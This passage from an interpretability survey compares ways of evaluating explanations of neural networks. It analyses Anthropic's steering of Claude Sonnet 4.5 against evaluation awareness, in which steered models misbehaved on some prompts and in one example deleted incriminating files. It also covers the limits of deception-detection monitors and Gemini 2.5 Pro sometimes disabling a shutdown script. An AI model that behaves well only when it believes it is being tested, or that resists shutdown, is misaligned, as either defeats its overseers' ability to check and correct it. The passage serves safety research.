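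| Test | Verdict on SAEs | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered | High scores are possible, but can come without insight | How well an SAE copies activations using few features |
| Eight measures (Karvonen and colleagues) | Better reconstruction does not reliably improve the other measures | Which SAE design suits which purpose |
| Blind ratings (Bricken and colleagues) | Features seem clearer than neurons | Plausibility to a rater |
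| Random networks (Heap and colleagues) | Label scores can be as high as for trained networks | Whether the score is evidence of learning |
| Different seeds (Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues) | Many features do not recur, but the regions they occupy do | Whether an SAE gives a complete and unique list of features |
| New kinds of text (Kissane and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues) | Some features fail to carry over | Claims about particular features |
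| Probing (Kantamneni and colleagues) | No consistent gain over ordinary probes | Detecting concepts already known |
| Steering (Wu and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen) | Behind prompting, but selected features do what their labels predict | Control of the model, and the truth of those labels |
| Finding unknown concepts | Some useful leads, with no controlled comparison of auditors | Suggesting claims for later tests |

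## Choosing evidence for a safety decision

SAEs, heatmaps, circuits and written labels all pass some tests and fail others. An engineer deciding whether to approve a network therefore needs to know which results should inform the decision. Several researchers have proposed a single standard for the whole field.

*Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Murdoch et al., 2019) proposed an early set of three criteria. The model should have predictive accuracy, meaning that it captures the real relationships in the data. The explanation should have descriptive accuracy, meaning that it captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. The explanation should also be relevant, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they care about.

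Predictive accuracy is a requirement on the model rather than the explanation. It makes sense for a biologist who trains a model to learn about genes, because a perfect explanation of a bad model would teach her little biology. For an auditor, though, an explanation can be valuable because the model is bad. For example, it could reveal that a network diagnoses disease from a hospital's watermark and will therefore do badly at other hospitals.

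Descriptive accuracy and relevance can also conflict. Suppose a diagram with 400 connections accounts for 95% of a behaviour, while a one-sentence summary accounts for 60% but is the only version a hospital's safety officer can use. Murdoch and colleagues would choose between them based on the audience's purpose. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to measure whether an explanation serves that purpose.

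### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Stephen Casper, who led the study of planted trojans, argued in 2023 that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help with practical problems. A Google DeepMind team that had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks came to a similar view, and described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

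The team starts a project from a "North Star", an important goal that researchers usually can't study directly, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal, which here could be suppressing the behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal. They try simple methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

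Google DeepMind attributes part of its slow progress with SAEs in 2024 to evaluating them by reconstruction error and sparsity. SAE designs improved on these measures, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for the tasks people wanted to use them for.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction from a researcher's hypothesis as a proxy task, provided that understanding the phenomenon would help with the larger goal. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The empirical-science account requires this kind of test, and the usefulness standard adds a rule for choosing which claims to test.

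Orgad and colleagues want all interpretability researchers to be judged partly by how useful their work is. They call work actionable if its findings inform a decision outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. They grade such work on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, so "could inform safety research" gets a low grade. Validation is how well the evidence supports the action's benefits. A detailed but untested plan for editing a model would be high on concreteness and low on validation.

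If the action changes a model's output, Orgad and colleagues would compare it with ordinary methods such as prompting and further training, and check that it works in other settings and leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged. If the action is a decision by a user, they would measure whether explanations improve the user's work. These tests resemble earlier metrics and user studies but are harder to pass, because an interpretability method has to beat the best alternative of any kind.

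### Objections to the usefulness standard

People can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes this for 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark, so the detector scores 90%. If a later model writes it for only 5 of 100 lies, the same detector catches 5%.

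*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the proposal but objects that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly look for ways in which the two could differ, test on different data, and change the task if necessary. This helps with the differences they think of, but to notice others they need an independent measurement of the goal. For the lie detector, they could collect lies that someone had confirmed from other evidence, such as server logs inconsistent with a model's report of its work.

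Another objection is that a tool can work without anyone knowing why. Google DeepMind sees this as a reason for optimism, since researchers can do useful work before they fully understand a network. The tool's record may be enough while conditions stay the same. But an engineer who relied on the SAE feature for "living room" because of its record in English would have had no warning that it would fail in French. She could retest the tool whenever conditions change if she can reproduce the new conditions, but that is hard to do for a future model's first serious attempt at sabotage.

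Early science also rarely shows what it will be useful for. In 2025, David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to track usefulness without demanding it immediately from every study. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, also argued in December 2025 for continuing to pursue a full understanding of networks. Google DeepMind accepts this as one bet among several, but would judge it by results on tasks.

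This disagreement is mostly about how researchers should spend the coming years. It matters little for a decision due this month, because neither side claims that anyone fully understands a large network today.

### Scientific standards for methods

Lee and colleagues connect each of their three requirements with a use. If a claim about the cause of a known fault is falsifiable, an engineer can test it by changing the component thought to be responsible. A reproducible finding can reveal a faulty mechanism behind an answer that looks correct, whereas a finding that disappears on the next run may be noise. A predictive claim can help people find failures nobody has seen.

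In Lee and colleagues' translation example, researchers might discover that the network's features for profession and gender are entangled. They could then write test sentences about female doctors before anyone complained of bias. Lee and colleagues consider falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on a claim, because the engineer also needs to know what will happen under conditions that differ from the original data.

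They rate four families of methods, two of them not yet described here, against these requirements. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then uses only those concepts to reach its answer. Attention methods treat a language model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, as an explanation.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
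|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three requirements. These ratings are judgements rather than experimental results. They also apply to methods, while falsifiability is a property of claims. A heatmap of attention weights may not lead to a testable claim, but Wang and colleagues made testable claims about particular attention heads and checked them by ablation. A probe can also be reliable on every run without showing that the network uses the information the probe detects. The table is a reasonable guide to which methods need extra checks, but an engineer still has to assess each specific claim.

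A method or finding can meet the scientific standard but not the usefulness standard, or the reverse. The claims about InceptionV1's curve detectors have passed demanding tests, but few safety decisions depend on them. A monitor may catch most harmful requests even if nobody can state a falsifiable claim about how it does so.

### Five scores and whether they measure one thing

Barez and colleagues try to combine these concerns in a single protocol with five dimensions. They measure causal validity with the ratios for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and use separate measures for the other four dimensions.

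| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of intervening? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
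| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three ratios |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Chance of fixing an error with it, minus the chance without it |

The protocol has five steps:

1. Specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what would count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons and ordinary probes.
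3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report every result, including failures and behaviour the method didn't explain.

Reporting everything makes it harder for researchers to publish only their best number, but their choices, such as where to set a threshold, still affect the result. Suppose that ablating a circuit changes the score by 3, 2, 0.1, 4 and 0 on five inputs. If a change must be at least 0.5 to count as meaningful, the circuit covers three of the five inputs, or 60%. With a threshold of 0.05, it covers four, or 80%.

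Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that other formulas may suit some cases better. They expect a complete evaluation to require a lot of resources, partly because studies with people take a long time. They also warn that a method's results may depend on the task, and they describe the protocol as a starting point.

The evidence suggests that the five scores don't usually rise and fall together. Some SAE designs reconstruct activations better but do worse on other measures, and people can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything. Without such a correlation, the scores would amount to one notion of interpretability only if there were a natural way to combine them.

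Combining the scores is also difficult. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 on the four dimensions that concern the network and 0.1 on helping people, while explanation B scores 0.6 on all five. A has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.60, but B has the higher minimum. A may be better for a program that will edit the network, and B for a safety officer who will question the network's answers. Barez and colleagues say that strong methods should do well on every dimension, which favours B, but requiring several good properties doesn't show that they are the same property.

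A false claim can also get high scores on all five. On the original training sentences, neither ablation nor volunteers' predictions could separate "doctor" from "male". Paraphrases wouldn't help, because a paraphrase such as "The doctor misplaced his stethoscope" keeps both the profession and the gender. The protocol's baselines are rival methods, so an auditor who uses it should also list rival claims and run tests on inputs for which those claims predict different results.

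### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness

In a 2025 safety audit before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did not misbehave in any of them, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. As the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains, a model that behaves well partly because it recognises a test ("evaluation awareness") might behave worse in real use.

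Anthropic first used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Features related to fake or fictional content were more active in the final version on the test scenarios. On the 100 invented scenarios, the researchers measured these features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model worked through a scenario, they pushed its activations away from one of these directions at every word, to make it treat the scenario as more real.

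| Test | Responses mentioning a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, steering with any of the directions reduced how often it mentioned a test. With most directions, the model misbehaved on 1–5% of prompts or on none. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved on about 11% of them, and on over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of the newer model's better behaviour.

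Google DeepMind uses this as its main example of useful interpretability, and describes it as revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That description overstates the result, because the figure is the highest rate for any of the directions, measured on invented scenarios in a model whose activations the researchers had changed. It does not estimate how often the unmodified model would misbehave in real use.

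Steering might also cause misbehaviour simply by disrupting the model. To check this, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features, and none caused misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but under the null test, a single direction that beats ten random ones only reaches a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. The evidence for the chosen directions as a group is stronger, because several of them caused misbehaviour and none of the random ones did.

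The random features were also the same size as the other SAE features, but the researchers scaled the directions from prompt pairs separately. If, as Google DeepMind says, the method that worked best used a single prompt pair, the random features were not an exact comparison for the strongest result. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual when it misbehaved in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning.

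A more serious rival explanation is that a direction could combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Pushing the model away from that direction would then cause misbehaviour even if the model's beliefs about being tested didn't affect its behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by steering the model in situations it appeared to take as real. If it misbehaved more often there too, the direction would probably represent more than recognition of tests. The financial-crimes result slightly favours Anthropic's view, since the model rarely mentioned a test there and steering caused no misbehaviour. But the model may have recognised the tests without saying so, or the scenarios may have been too weak to elicit misbehaviour.

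The researchers also checked whether the SAE features predict the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features predicted misbehaviour in these responses better than chance, but only weakly. So evaluation awareness may influence the model's ordinary behaviour, but these features account for only a small part of the variation.

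On the metric-based account, the experiment shows that a score of 0% rose to at most 8–9% under stated conditions, and it gives a reason to distrust the original score as a measure of alignment. It shows much less on the user-study account, because nobody compared auditors who could steer the model with auditors who could not. Orgad and colleagues rate the audit highly for concreteness and validation. But Anthropic's conclusions from the investigation are mainly recommendations, such as making tests more realistic, and include no release decision that would have been different without it.

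On the empirical-science account, the experiment is evidence that something represented along these directions affects the model's behaviour on some of these prompts. It does not show that the model behaves well in order to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of such a strategy and says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. Recognising a test might instead cue the model's ethical principles.

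Not knowing the mechanism makes results on later models harder to interpret. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering of Claude Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that changes in training had made the model's good behaviour depend less on recognising tests. If so, the steering worked and the result is reassuring. But the steering directions might have missed whatever the new model was using to recognise tests silently, which would make the result much less reassuring, and the size of the effect can't show which explanation is right.

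Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Evidence for three decisions

The best evidence depends on the decision. Suppose a company wants to use a probe to raise an alarm when a model seems to be deceiving a user. The company needs evidence that the probe will catch enough cases without too many false alarms, and it can get much of that evidence without knowing how the network works.

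Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of a million conversations involve deception. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 conversations. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The company therefore also has to test whether its staff can pick out the 90 real cases from about 10,000 alarms. If the probe responds to a topic that often accompanies deception rather than to deception itself, both results could change when users start discussing other topics.

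Clearing a model for release is harder because the company wants to know that the model has no serious fault. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools, including sparse autoencoders, capture only part of what a network represents, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers also lack confirmed examples of the sophisticated deception they most want to detect, so they can't directly measure how often their tools would miss it.

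Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He does not conclude that companies should rely on behavioural tests instead, since those could also fail to detect a deceptive model. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, though they accept that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely an unsolved problem. Their argument is compatible with Nanda's view, because interpretability could be necessary without being sufficient.

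Another layer of checking helps more if it fails for different reasons from the existing layers. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but if the same faults escape both, they still miss 20%. Steering could add a lot to behavioural tests if it works on models that recognise those tests, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment doesn't measure how often it would fail.

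Explaining an incident is usually easier, because investigators have a specific event to study and can often reproduce it. Google DeepMind investigated why its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

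The new prompt tested their explanation, because a model determined to avoid shutdown might have ignored it. But the result doesn't rule out a weak tendency to avoid shutdown, since a model with that tendency might also obey a firmer instruction. To distinguish this tendency from confusion, the researchers could keep the conflicting instructions but replace shutdown with something harmless, such as changing the screen's colour. If the model interfered just as often, a special resistance to shutdown would be a less likely explanation.

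| Decision | Claim at stake | Metric-based evidence | User-study evidence | Empirical-science evidence | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a monitor | It will catch enough harmful cases in real use, with a manageable number of false alarms | Detection and false-alarm rates on realistic new data, compared with simpler monitors | Whether staff act correctly on real and false alarms | What the monitor responds to, tested on cases where the harm and its usual signs come apart | Whether it will work on new kinds of harm, or after the model changes |
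| Clearing a model for release | The model has no fault serious enough to prevent release | Behavioural test scores, and the share of planted faults that a search finds | Whether auditors find hidden faults more often with the tools than without them | Tests of particular suspicions, such as whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test | That no serious fault exists, especially one unlike those anybody planted or suspected |
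| Explaining an incident | A particular cause produced this behaviour | How much the behaviour changes when investigators remove or alter the suspected cause | Whether engineers given the explanation can predict or prevent similar incidents | Predictions on new cases that separate the suspected cause from its rivals | Whether other causes contributed, and whether the same cause explains other incidents |
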